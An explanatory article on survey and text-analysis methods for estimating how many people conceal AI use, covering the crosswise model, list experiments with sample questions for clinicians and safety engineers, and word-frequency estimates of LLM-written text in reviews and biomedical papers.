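Crosswise questions are odd, and some people tick a box without working out which one is right. If a share r of respondents choose at random, the average estimate becomes

(1 − r)π + r/2

Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. If 20% of respondents answer at random, a true rate of 5% appears as 14%, while a true rate of 40% appears as 42%. The error is largest for rare behavior, such as using a banned tool at a hospital where almost everyone complies. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents are inattentive. The 30% figure comes from Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), *Pouring water into wine*.

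For years, researchers judged the crosswise model by whether it produced higher figures than direct questions, which they usually took to mean that more people had told the truth. This kept them from noticing that random answers could also raise the figures. Crosswise figures are usually higher, and Schnell and Thomas's *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* found an average difference of 4.88 points across 141 items. If 12% of respondents answered at random about something that 10% of people do, the crosswise estimate would be 4.8 points too high, even if the method drew no extra honest answers.

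Höglinger and Diekmann exposed the problem by asking about things that almost nobody in their sample could have experienced. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) reports that practically nobody said they had received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection, when asked directly, but the crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. Random answering by 16% and 10% of respondents, respectively, would produce those figures, but Höglinger and Diekmann looked for the cause and found no consistent pattern.

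Höglinger and Jann then checked individual answers against known behavior. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each play a dice game that paid $2 to those who said they had won. In one version, players predicted a roll without telling anyone the prediction, so they could cheat without being caught. The researchers calculated that about 25% cheated, based on the excess of winners over the one in six expected by chance. When asked directly, about 10% of the cheaters confessed, and forced response did no better. The crosswise model produced confessions from almost 30% of the cheaters, but also false confessions from 10.7% of the honest players.

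The method's overall estimate, a little over 15%, was the closest to the true rate of any method tested. But about half of that 15% came from people who hadn't cheated, because honest players outnumbered cheaters three to one. A researcher who saw only the total would have greatly overestimated how many cheaters answered truthfully.

In the other version, players had to roll a six, and the website could obviously record the result. Only 5% cheated, and about 70% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. The direct estimate was accurate, the crosswise estimate was about 8 percentage points too high, and the forced-response estimate was slightly negative. Clinicians who know that their hospital logs every use of its approved LLM are in a similar position, and a direct question may work better for them.

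Meisters and colleagues used a more tempting task with 2,713 members of a German survey panel. They asked people to solve three anagrams, the last practically impossible, and offered a lottery ticket to anyone who said they had solved all three. More than half said they had.

| Question format | Cheating estimate | Honest people who "admitted" cheating | Cheaters who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
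| Direct question | 11.8% | 2.5% | 81.8% |
| Crosswise, brief instructions | 30.8% | 14.3% | 56.7% |
| Crosswise, detailed instructions and checks | 25.5% | 13.1% | 66.0% |

The true rate was between 57% and 59% in each group, so every format's estimate was far too low. Random answering can't explain the whole gap, because it would produce false admissions and false denials at the same rate. With brief instructions, it could account for 14 of the 57 percentage points of false denial. Most of the rest probably came from cheaters who understood the question well enough to lie.

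### Repairs, and how well they work

Comprehension checks are the obvious remedy. Meisters and colleagues gave respondents in the third group imagined cases, such as a person born in February who hadn't exaggerated their score, and asked which answer that person should choose. Respondents had up to three attempts at each question. Only 12% answered every question correctly on the first attempt, and 69% did so within three attempts.

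Among people with at least 12 years of schooling who passed the checks, false admissions fell to 0%, though the standard error was 4.4 points, so the true figure could be about 8%. Among less educated people who passed, the figure was 25%. Clinicians and engineers belong to the group that the checks helped. However, the median time for this part of the survey rose from 43 seconds to 380, and 19% of people dropped out, compared with 3% under the brief instructions. The better-educated people who passed also denied real cheating more often (71%) than everyone with that schooling in the detailed group (64%). Meisters and colleagues had foreseen this possibility, since a person who understands the method is better able to appear innocent.

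Atsusaka and Stevenson leave the inattentive respondents in and correct for them. They add a second crosswise question, the anchor, whose sensitive statement is true of nobody, such as having paid a bribe to move up an organ waiting list. If everyone pays attention and the harmless statement has a frequency of 0.25, then 75% should say "both or neither". Random answers pull that share towards 50%, so it reveals how many people were attentive:

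attentive share = (share saying "both or neither" to the anchor − 0.5) / (0.5 − p)

With 70% saying "both or neither", the attentive share is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. The researcher then reverses the distortion in the main question:

corrected estimate = [crosswise estimate − (1 − attentive share)/2] / attentive share

An apparent 14% becomes (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the true 5%.

The correction assumes that inattentive people pick each answer half the time, which a survey can arrange by showing the options in random order. It also assumes that people are as attentive to the anchor as to the main question, and that neither question changes the answer to the other. In 8,000 simulations, the corrected estimator removed the bias, even in samples of 200. The simulations were designed to meet these assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but give little evidence about how real respondents behave.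 The correction also adds noise. In the example, with 1,000 people, the standard error grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 5, which is too large to distinguish 5% from zero.

Older surveys have no anchor, but researchers can still recalculate their results for different assumed shares of random answers. An uncorrected estimate of 14% falls to 10% if one respondent in ten answered at random, and to zero if 28% did. Atsusaka and Stevenson tried this for 49 published estimates and concluded that many would differ clearly from direct-questioning estimates only if fewer than 20% of respondents were inattentive.

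Another fix, the extended crosswise model, detects whether some people always pick the same answer. Half the sample gets the harmless statement "born in January to March" and the other half gets "born in April to December". The two halves should yield the same estimate, but if the true rate is 40% and 10% of people always choose "both or neither", the first half gives 31% and the second 51%. The comparison can't detect random answering, which moves both estimates towards 50% by the same amount. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) therefore corrects for it either by adding a control statement with known answers or by giving less weight to people who finished implausibly fast. It applies both corrections to four surveys of doping among elite athletes. An earlier version of the model, in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model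 with a number sequence randomizer* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), replaced the birthday with a number sequence designed to leave almost no room for evasive answers.

None of these corrections recovers the true answers of people who lie deliberately and consistently. However, *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (November 2026) found in simulations that crosswise confidence intervals kept roughly their stated reliability when some respondents lied. These results are preliminary, and the simulations gave shame and boasting equal weight, although shame is likely to be much stronger under a ban.

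### A question for clinicians

No study appears to have used randomized response or the crosswise model to measure AI use in any population. The two closest studies used list experiments. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, studied Vietnamese undergraduates, and *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) studied online research participants. It is therefore unknown whether clinicians would answer a crosswise question about AI more honestly than a direct one.

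The wording below is for a hospital that requires clinicians to note AI use in the patient's record. It names specific actions and a short period, and uses a birthday the hospital can't look up.

> Think of a friend or relative whose birthday you know but the hospital does not. Keep that person in mind. We will not ask who it is.
>
> **Statement A:** In the past 30 days, I used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot to write or reword part of a patient's record or letter, and I did not note this in the record.
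>
> **Statement B:** The person I have in mind was born in January, February or March.
>
> Which of these is correct?
>
> - Both statements are true, or neither is true.
> - Exactly one statement is true. (Please do not say which.)

Before answering this question, clinicians should try one practice case with feedback: "Suppose you had not used an AI tool, and your friend was born in February. Which answer would you give?" The correct answer is "exactly one". This takes only seconds, though it will catch fewer misunderstandings than the full set of checks.

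The anchor question should look the same as the main question but use a different friend's birthday in statement B. Its statement A could be "In the past 30 days, I sold a patient's record to an AI company", which should be true of almost nobody. The survey software should randomize the order of the two questions and of the answer options. Researchers should also check the 25% figure against birth statistics for the countries the staff come from.

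Suppose 1,000 clinicians respond, and 57.2% choose "both or neither" for the main question and 72.5% for the anchor. The uncorrected estimate is 35.6%, the attentive share is 90%, and the corrected estimate is 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 41%. With only 100 clinicians, the interval would run from roughly 12% to 56%, so a small hospital would learn very little from its own survey and should pool it with others.

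## List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents read several statements and report only how many are true of them. The count hides their answer to the sensitive statement, so they don't need a randomizing device such as a coin or a friend's birthday. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, trace the idea to a 1979 proposal by Raghavarao and Federer, and the alternative name "item count technique" to Miller in 1984. They argue that most people can see why a count protects them, but many can't see why a randomizing device would.

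### From two averages to a percentage

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many safety engineers used an LLM on a safety document last month without recording it. The researcher randomly splits the engineers in half. One half sees four innocuous statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a fifth saying that they used an LLM in this way. Each engineer reports only how many of the statements are true of them.

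Because chance decides who gets which list, both halves should agree with the same number of innocuous statements on average. The extra statement adds one to the count of everyone for whom it is true and nothing to anyone else's, so

average count on the long list = average count on the short list + share who used an LLM

The estimate is therefore the difference between the two averages. If the short list averages 1.90 and the long list 2.25, the estimate is 0.35, or 35%.

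The innocuous statements hide individual answers, but they also make the estimate noisy, because people differ in how many of them are true. With s₁ and s₀ as the standard deviations of the counts on the long and short lists, and n₁ and n₀ as the numbers of respondents,

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

With 500 engineers in each half and standard deviations of 1 in the item counts, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 47%. If all 1,000 engineers answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The list experiment would need 17 to 18 times as many people to match that. Blair and Imai found an even larger difference in a 1991 American survey of racial attitudes, where the standard error was 5.0 points for the list and would have been 0.7 for a direct question.

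### Two assumptions

The subtraction works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change people's answers to the other statements. An engineer alarmed by a statement about unrecorded AI use might become cautious and leave one harmless statement out of their count. If one engineer in ten did this, the estimate would fall by 10 percentage points.

Blair and Imai devised a test for such "design effects". It relies on the fact that the extra statement can only raise a person's count, and by no more than one. For any number y,

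share with exactly y innocuous statements true who also have the sensitive trait = share answering y or less on the short list − share answering y or less on the long list

People for whom y innocuous statements are true should answer y on the short list, and should answer more than y on the longer list only if the sensitive statement is also true. The share of people answering y or less on the short list, minus the same share on the longer list, therefore estimates the share who have y true innocuous statements and the sensitive trait. A similar subtraction gives the share who have y true innocuous statements but not the trait. None of these shares can be negative, so a clearly negative estimate means that the assumption that people answer this way has failed.

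In the 1991 survey, one sensitive item was a black family moving in next door. The estimated share of white respondents upset by that item alone was −1.7%, and the test narrowly rejected the assumption of no design effect. A list with the same three innocuous items and a sensitive item about affirmative action passed the test. Passing is only weak evidence that there is no design effect. In some simulations, the test had no chance of detecting one at any sample size, particularly when about half of respondents had the trait. The test can also miss design effects that raise some people's counts and lower others'.

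The method also assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly, which is harder to check. A user for whom all five statements are true would reveal their AI use by answering "five", so they may say "four" instead (a ceiling effect). A user for whom only the sensitive statement is true may say "zero" instead of "one" for fear that someone will guess which statement it is (a floor effect). Both effects lower the estimate, and researchers can limit them by choosing the other statements so that few people find all or none of them true.

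Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, points out that the method can only help with people who have some wish to answer truthfully and would do so with more privacy. An engineer who is determined to hide AI use can leave it out of the count, and the omission is undetectable if the reported count is in the middle of the range.

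### Better lists

The usual advice is to include one statement that is true of most people, one that is true of very few, and a pair that are seldom true together. If early risers are rarely night owls, for example, a statement about each will add one to most people's count. This keeps people's counts away from the extremes and makes them less noisy.

The estimate is more precise when the number of innocuous statements that are true varies less between respondents, but too little variation fails to protect them. If exactly two innocuous statements were true of everyone, the short list would add no noise, but on the long list every AI user would have to answer "three" and every non-user "two", which would reveal who used AI.

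A double list is more precise than a single list because it uses each respondent twice. Everyone answers two lists with different innocuous statements. Half see the sensitive statement on the first list and half on the second, and the researcher averages the two estimates. *Trading HIV for sheep*, a study of sex workers in Senegal, used this design to ask about condoms. In the example with 1,000 engineers, it would cut the standard error from 6.3 points to about 4.5 if people's counts on the two lists were unrelated, and further if people with high counts on one list tended to have high counts on the other.

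### Careless counting

Some people pick a number without reading the list. If they choose at random, they average 2 on the short list, where answers run from zero to four, and 2.5 on the long list, where they run from zero to five. The difference of half a statement looks like a 50% rate of AI use, so random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as in the crosswise model. With 10% of people answering at random, a true rate of 5% appears as 9.5%. The two averages differ by half a statement however long the list is, although Ahlquist suggests that the bias disappears as the list gets longer.

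Researchers can add a placebo item, a statement that is true of nobody, to the short list so that both halves of the sample choose from the same range of numbers. Random answers then have the same average in both halves and pull the estimate towards zero, for example from a true 5% to 4.5%. The placebo must also be dull, because a startling statement could affect how people answer the others.

Researchers can also run a separate list about something that almost never happens. Ahlquist, Mayer and Jackman asked about abduction by aliens in a survey of 3,000 Americans. The difference in averages was close to zero, as it should be, but 2.4% of those given the long list claimed all five experiences in a single year: alien abduction, jury service, a tax audit, a cancelled flight and telemarketing calls. Between 2% and 3% also claimed every item on the lists about voter impersonation and texting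 while driving. When someone claims every item, the answer is therefore often a mistake.

List experiments have a mixed record. According to *Unraveling honest responding*, a systematic review, 52% of the list experiments it covered reduced sensitivity bias. Some of the others may have been too small to detect a real difference. A validation study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, which Ahlquist cites, found that list estimates were biased relative to a known true rate, but less so than estimates from direct questions.

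### Students who cheated with AI

Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at four schools of Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. A control group of 457 saw only four innocuous statements, about having served on the class management board, having received a top mark, planning to take summer courses and planning to take a master's degree. A second group of 467 saw these four and "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT". A third group of 462 saw the same four and a statement about intending to cheat this way in future. The control group then answered direct questions about both past and intended cheating with ChatGPT.

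Respondents in the control group said that an average of 1.821 statements applied to them. The average was 2.058 in the group whose list also included a statement about past cheating, and the difference gives an estimate that 23.7% had cheated. Only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted the design for undergraduates in their second year or above, recruited through the survey platform Prolific in August 2024. The control group of 616 saw six innocuous statements, such as one about wearing reading glasses. The other 640 students also saw "I used AI tools to cheat on any of my university assessments", which covered the past 12 months. Because a count of 0 or 7 would reveal a student's answer to the AI statement, Newton merged the two into a single option, "0 or 7", and counted everyone who chose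 it as zero. The list estimate of cheating with AI was 21.9%, compared with 8.9% from a direct question.

| Study and behavior | List estimate (95% interval) | Direct answer | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, past cheating | 23.7% (10% to 37%) | 9.6% | 14.0 (0.3 to 28) |
| Nguyen and Goto, intention to cheat | 21.6% (8% to 35%) | 22.5% | −0.9 (−15 to 13) |
| Newton, past cheating | 21.9% (9% to 35%) | 8.9% | 13.1 (0.2 to 26) |

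Either gap for past cheating could almost be due to chance, since both intervals nearly reach zero, but it is less likely that both are. The average of the two gaps, weighted by precision, is about 13.5 points, with a standard error of 4.8. Careless counting can't easily explain them either. In Newton's study, both groups chose from seven options, so random answers would have averaged the same in each group and lowered the list estimate. In the Vietnamese study, about a third of the students would have had to answer at random to produce the whole gap, although even 10% doing so would add 4 points.

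The Vietnamese result has other weaknesses. When Nguyen and Goto adjusted for students' characteristics and their school, the list estimate fell to 20.4%, which leaves a gap too small to be statistically significant. To check for dishonest counting, they noted that fewer than 9% of answers in any group fell at either extreme. Few students were therefore exposed, but the rest may still have answered dishonestly. The estimates for smaller groups are too noisy to use. Among women in their first two years, the list estimate was −10%, with a standard error of 12.7 points. The finding that older female students cheat far more depends on a comparison with that impossible figure.

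Oddly, 22.5% of the students openly said they intended to cheat, but only 9.6% admitted having done so. Fear of punishment may explain the difference, because the university could expel repeat offenders for past cheating but not for planning to cheat. The schools also sent the survey through their internal management systems, which may have made students doubt that it was anonymous.

Newton's gap between the list and direct estimates may largely reflect a difference in wording. The direct question offered a third answer, that the student had used AI but didn't know if it was cheating, and 9.4% chose it. Students given the list had no such option and had to decide whether the statement was true. If all the unsure students had counted their use as cheating, the direct figure would be 18.3% and the gap would shrink to less than 4 points. If half had, the gap would be about 8 points, well within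 what chance could produce.

Newton's pilot also showed how easily people misunderstand counting questions. In an attention check with one true statement out of six, many participants answered "5" because the true statement was fifth on the list. Newton then reworded the check and labelled the statements with letters. A weakness of the main survey was that Newton recruited the two groups in alternating batches instead of randomly assigning each student, although the groups had similar demographics.

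### Workers on a survey platform

The most recent list experiment on AI use studied people whose work was filling in surveys. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 504 directly about AI use and gave the other 1,996 a double list. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study", which did not mention cheating or breaking rules.

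The team took unusual care over the design. They chose the innocuous statements after two pilots. All were about the workers' recent studies, such as whether the latest one had involved audio or video, and each list had one that was often true, one sometimes true and one rarely true. Respondents had to solve a practice example before continuing. Tests for design effects found no problem.

The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%), compared with 11.3% from direct questioning. The 2.9-point gap was not statistically significant, but a real gap of up to about 8 points would also fit the data.

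The list estimate may understate how many workers had something to hide. The same team examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68.4% had used it to help with a study at least once. In a follow-up of the survey sample, 63.4% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those people resembled the 408, at least 43% of the survey sample had used ChatGPT on a study, three times the list estimate.

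Dishonesty is only one possible reason for this difference. The 408 workers averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, and only 13.5% of the workers had received help on 2% or more of their submissions. Many may have forgotten one or two occasions, or not thought of a quick query as help. An LLM classified the conversations and disagreed with a human on 12 of 100 submissions. A single false alarm in a worker's long history would be enough to count that worker as a user. Asking about the past month would have reduced both forgetting and false alarms.

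These studies give no correction factor for engineers or clinicians, and no published list experiment appears to have covered AI use in either group. Students who agree with a statement containing the word "cheat" are admitting to wrongdoing, and students disagreed about what the word covers. One of Newton's respondents had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said this was not cheating, while another had it turn research notes into a first draft and said it was. Professionals often use AI under vague rules or none, and penalties for breaking the rules vary widely. The student results suggest that a protected question is most useful where the behavior is clearly against the rules and punishable.

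### A list for safety engineers

The list below is for engineers whose employer requires them to record any AI use in safety documents, such as hazard analyses and test procedures.

> How many of these statements were true of you in the past 30 days? Please give only the number, and do not say which ones.
>
> - I read or watched a news report about an accident.
> - On most workdays, I got up before 6:30 a.m.
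> - I used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot to write or change part of a safety document, and I did not record this.
> - On most workdays, I was still awake at midnight.
> - I answered a question on an online engineering forum.

The statement about the news should be true of most engineers, so few should report a count of zero. Few will have answered a question on a forum, which makes it unlikely that an engineer will count every statement as true. The two statements about sleep are the negatively correlated pair. The AI statement names specific actions and a short period, like the crosswise question for clinicians.

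All four innocuous statements are about things the employer can't easily look up. A statement about business travel would fit the topic better, but a manager with access to travel records could subtract it from the engineer's count. At a company that doesn't build submarines, the control group's list could include a placebo such as "I worked on a submarine" in place of the AI statement.

A pilot would have to establish how common each statement is. Suppose that 85% of engineers saw news of an accident, 10% answered a forum question, 45% rose early and 40% stayed up late, with 10% doing both. If AI use is unrelated to these habits, the answers to the long list would be distributed like this:

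| Answer | Engineers with unrecorded AI use | Other engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 28.3% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% |

With 1,000 engineers and a true rate of 35%, the standard error would be about 5.1 points. Fewer than 1% of users would have to disclose their use by answering "5", but a lower answer can also be evidence of use. Users are about four times as likely as others to answer "3", so a manager who saw that answer should raise the probability of unrecorded use from 35% to 69%. A "4" would raise it to 89%. An outside organisation should therefore collect the answers and give the employer only the totals.

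The survey should begin with a practice count, as the Prolific study did. Engineers should also type their answer, or choose from options in random order. Ahlquist recommends this because people who always click in the same place to rush through a survey could otherwise all choose the highest number.

### Describing the people who conceal

A list experiment can show which groups hide their AI use, but not whether a particular engineer used AI. The half of respondents whose list omits the AI item give their count, and then the researcher asks them directly whether they used AI. The researcher compares these direct answers with the list estimate within each group.

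Suppose 400 of the 1,000 engineers are juniors and 600 are seniors, and the results are as follows.

| | List estimate | Direct answer | Concealed | Concealed, as a share of all engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 50% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Seniors | 25% | 20% | 5% | 3% |

Juniors are twice as likely as seniors to use AI without recording it, but the two groups admit to it at the same rate when asked directly. Juniors make up 80% of those who conceal it when asked, though they are only 40% of the staff.

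Blair and Imai used regression models to extend this comparison to several characteristics at once. In a 1994 survey of white Americans, they estimated that people without a college degree were much more likely than graduates to hide their anger about affirmative action, whichever party they supported. They acknowledged that some groups may also be more willing to lie on the list. If senior engineers left the AI statement out of their counts, they would appear honest in the table above.

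In *Characterizing Misreporters*, Deal (2025) registered a study that uses the extra item as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation that can identify a hidden group. Deal planned to recruit 2,500 people on Prolific and describe the earnings, age, health and politics of those who conceal their sexual orientation or suicidal thoughts. Researchers could use the same approach to describe the experience, workload and specialism of engineers who conceal AI use.

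Some of the regression models depend heavily on the few people who give extreme answers, because an answer of "5" on a five-item list counts as certain proof of the sensitive trait. In the alien abduction survey, such a model gave a high estimate of the abduction rate even though the simple difference in averages was close to zero. Ahlquist advises against using this kind of model when fewer than about 20 to 25 people give the highest answer. Nguyen and Goto, who used simpler methods, had only ten such people in each of their long-list groups.

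Splitting the sample also makes each estimate noisier. With standard deviations of 1, the list estimate would have a standard error of 10 points for juniors and about 8 for seniors, so the 25-point difference in concealment would not quite be statistically significant. A company with 1,000 engineers could therefore estimate how much AI use they conceal overall, but would learn little about which groups conceal more.

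## Estimating AI use from word frequencies

LLMs use certain words more often than people do. When many people write with LLMs, those words become more common across a body of text, even if no single document can be identified as written with an LLM. In reviews for the 2024 ICLR conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier years, and ten or eleven times as likely to contain "commendable" or "intricate". Researchers can use these shifts to estimate LLM use across millions of documents without asking the writers.

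Researchers estimate AI use from word frequencies in two main ways. The mixture estimator, which He and Bu used on abstracts, relies on samples of human and LLM writing. Excess-vocabulary methods, which need no LLM samples, extend each word's frequency trend from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and measure how far the word's actual frequency exceeds that trend.

### The mixture estimator

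In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues built the mixture estimator that several later studies adapted. They started with about 40,000 reviews from the ICLR conferences of 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT. They had an LLM write its own reviews, using the papers and the review instructions. For each adjective, they calculated the share of sentences containing it in each set of reviews. They chose adjectives because other parts of speech gave less stable results.

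They used these shares to calculate how probable any sentence x would be in human writing, P(x), and in LLM writing, Q(x). To get P(x), they multiplied together the human share for every adjective in the sentence and one minus the human share for every adjective not in it. They calculated Q(x) the same way from the LLM shares. This assumes that adjectives occur independently, which isn't quite true but keeps the calculation manageable.

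If an LLM wrote a share α of the sentences, each sentence has probability (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log-likelihood of α = sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

The estimate is the value of α that makes this sum largest.

Suppose only one adjective is counted, and it appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 20 of 1,000 new sentences. The log-likelihood is −102.0 if α is zero, −98.0 if it is 10% and −100.0 if it is 20%. It is highest at 10% because 900 human sentences should contain the adjective 9 times and 100 LLM sentences 11 times, for the 20 observed. The standard error of this estimate would be 4.4 percentage points, so in practice researchers use many adjectives and far more sentences.

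Liang and colleagues tested the estimator by mixing LLM-written reviews into reviews from before ChatGPT, at known rates of up to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true rate for ICLR and for NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. This is good evidence that the method works when people use an LLM much as the researchers did.

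For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimates were 6.5% at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase. The method also gave estimates of 1.6% to 2.4% for conference reviews written before ChatGPT's release, so a small part of each figure is probably error.

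These figures are shares of sentences, so the ICLR figure could mean that a tenth of reviewers had an LLM write everything or that a fifth had it write half. It is also little evidence of who did the thinking. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When they reduced human reviews to outlines and had an LLM expand them again, the method counted nearly all of the result as LLM text. It would therefore count a review the same whether the LLM expanded a reviewer's detailed notes or wrote the whole review for someone who hadn't read the paper.

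*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied the method to 1.1 million papers. It estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in abstracts in computer science, 8.9% in *Nature* family journals and 7.7% in mathematics. For November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the method gave 2.5% for mathematics, so up to a third of the later mathematics figure may be error.

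### Two estimates from the same abstracts

A mixture estimator's results depend heavily on the prompts and models researchers use to produce their LLM text. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts on arXiv were in LLM style by January 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated about 18% for the following month. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, cite this gap as a sign of that dependence.

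Geng and Trotta had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, process older abstracts with the prompt "Revise the following sentences". This doubled how often "significant" appeared in computer science abstracts, from 0.09 to 0.18 times per abstract. Suppose its use in real abstracts had risen to 0.12. That is a third of the way from 0.09 to 0.18, so the estimate from this word would be 33%. If a different prompt had tripled its use, to 0.27, the same real abstracts would give an estimate of 17%.

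Liang and colleagues wanted to count only text that an LLM had changed beyond spelling and grammar, so their LLM samples probably differed more from human writing than lightly revised abstracts do. That would lower their estimate. Mismatched samples also skewed estimates in Geng and Trotta's tests. When they calibrated the method on text from one prompt and tested it on text from a more specific prompt, most of the estimates were too high. They therefore called their result "LLM impact" instead of a proportion, and warned that it could exceed 100%.

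Neither figure is simply wrong. The 35% estimate assumes that every LLM user typed Geng and Trotta's prompt, and nobody knows what prompts they used. Under that assumption, LLM use in 35% of abstracts would produce the observed shift in word frequencies.

### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used no LLM text, so they did not have to choose a prompt. They looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier trends predicted. They found 379 such marker words that could appear in a research paper on any topic, from the rare "delves" to the very common "these".

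Holzwarth and colleagues applied an extended version of the method to the full text of 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research. For each marker word, they calculated the share of each month's papers that contained it from 2018 to 2022. They fitted a straight line to those 60 monthly values and continued it to the end of 2025 to predict the share that would have contained the word without LLMs.

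In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the line predicted 33%. If the line is right, LLMs added the word to at least 17% of abstracts, so people used LLMs on at least that share.

This minimum rises to 25% if LLM users were no more likely than other authors to have left out "these" on their own. Of every 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained the word anyway, so an LLM could add it only to the other 67. It did so in 17 of them, or 25%. The share of authors who used an LLM must be at least that high, because an LLM doesn't add "these" every time.

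In symbols, let q be the observed share of documents containing the word, h the share expected without LLMs, m the share among documents that LLMs edited or wrote, and β the share of documents on which people used an LLM. Then

q = (1 − β)h + βm

and therefore

β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h) ≥ q − h

For "these", the two bounds are 25% (0.17/0.67) and 17%. The true figure could be much higher. If 60% of LLM-edited abstracts contained "these", β would be 63% (0.17/0.27).

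### From a bound to an estimate

The bound would equal the true share if every LLM-edited document contained the marker. No single word comes close to that, but a set of words can, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted documents containing at least one word from a set.

In the invented example below, people used an LLM on half of the documents. Each marker word appears in 2% of human documents and 10% of LLM documents, independently of the others. The last column shows the effect of the researcher's prediction for human documents being one percentage point too low.

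| Words in the set | Human documents with a marker | LLM documents with a marker | All documents with a marker | Bound on LLM use | Bound if prediction is 1 point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 65.1% | 41.7% | 29% | 30% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 95.8% | 70.6% | 46% | 47% |
| 100 | 86.7% | Nearly 100% | 93.4% | 50% | 53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

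With 100 words, the bound reaches the true 50%. With 300 words, nearly every human document also contains a marker, so the calculation divides one tiny number by another, and a small error in the prediction causes a large error in the result.

To choose the set, Holzwarth and colleagues included every marker word whose frequency in 2024 was below a threshold. They tried 19 thresholds, discarded any that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one with the highest bound. At that threshold, nearly all documents usually contained a marker, so they assumed the bound was close to the true value and treated it as an estimate. The figure is then no longer a guaranteed minimum. Choosing the highest of several noisy figures also tends to give one that is too high by chance, although the limit on the standard error keeps this effect small.

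The standard error combines the uncertainty in the observed share with that in the prediction:

standard error = √[variance of q / (1 − h)² + (1 − q)² × variance of h / (1 − h)⁴]

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the squares and makes the second term negative. This is probably an error only in the text, since the reported standard errors look reasonable, but anyone copying the method should use the corrected formula.

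Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words. Each word appeared in 4% of human documents on average and was 1.5 to 6 times as common in LLM documents. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share at every level of use from 0% to 100%. This shows that the bound can be close to the true share when there are many marker words. But human vocabulary did not change in the simulation, so the test couldn't show whether a line fitted to 2018–2022 correctly predicts how people would write in 2025.

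### Estimates by section and country

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates rose in every part of the paper from 2023 on. The last column uses random excerpts of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, because a longer text gives authors more chances to use an LLM and the LLM more chances to add a marker.

| Part of paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | Excerpts, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
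| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

By December 2025, LLMs had apparently edited or written at least some of the text in 89% of papers, but only 40% of random excerpts showed signs of this. The figure was lowest for excerpts from Methods sections (32%) and highest for those from Discussion sections (68%), which would make sense if authors get more help with argument than with describing their laboratory work. The excerpt figures are more likely to be too low than those for full papers, because an LLM-edited paragraph can easily contain no marker word.

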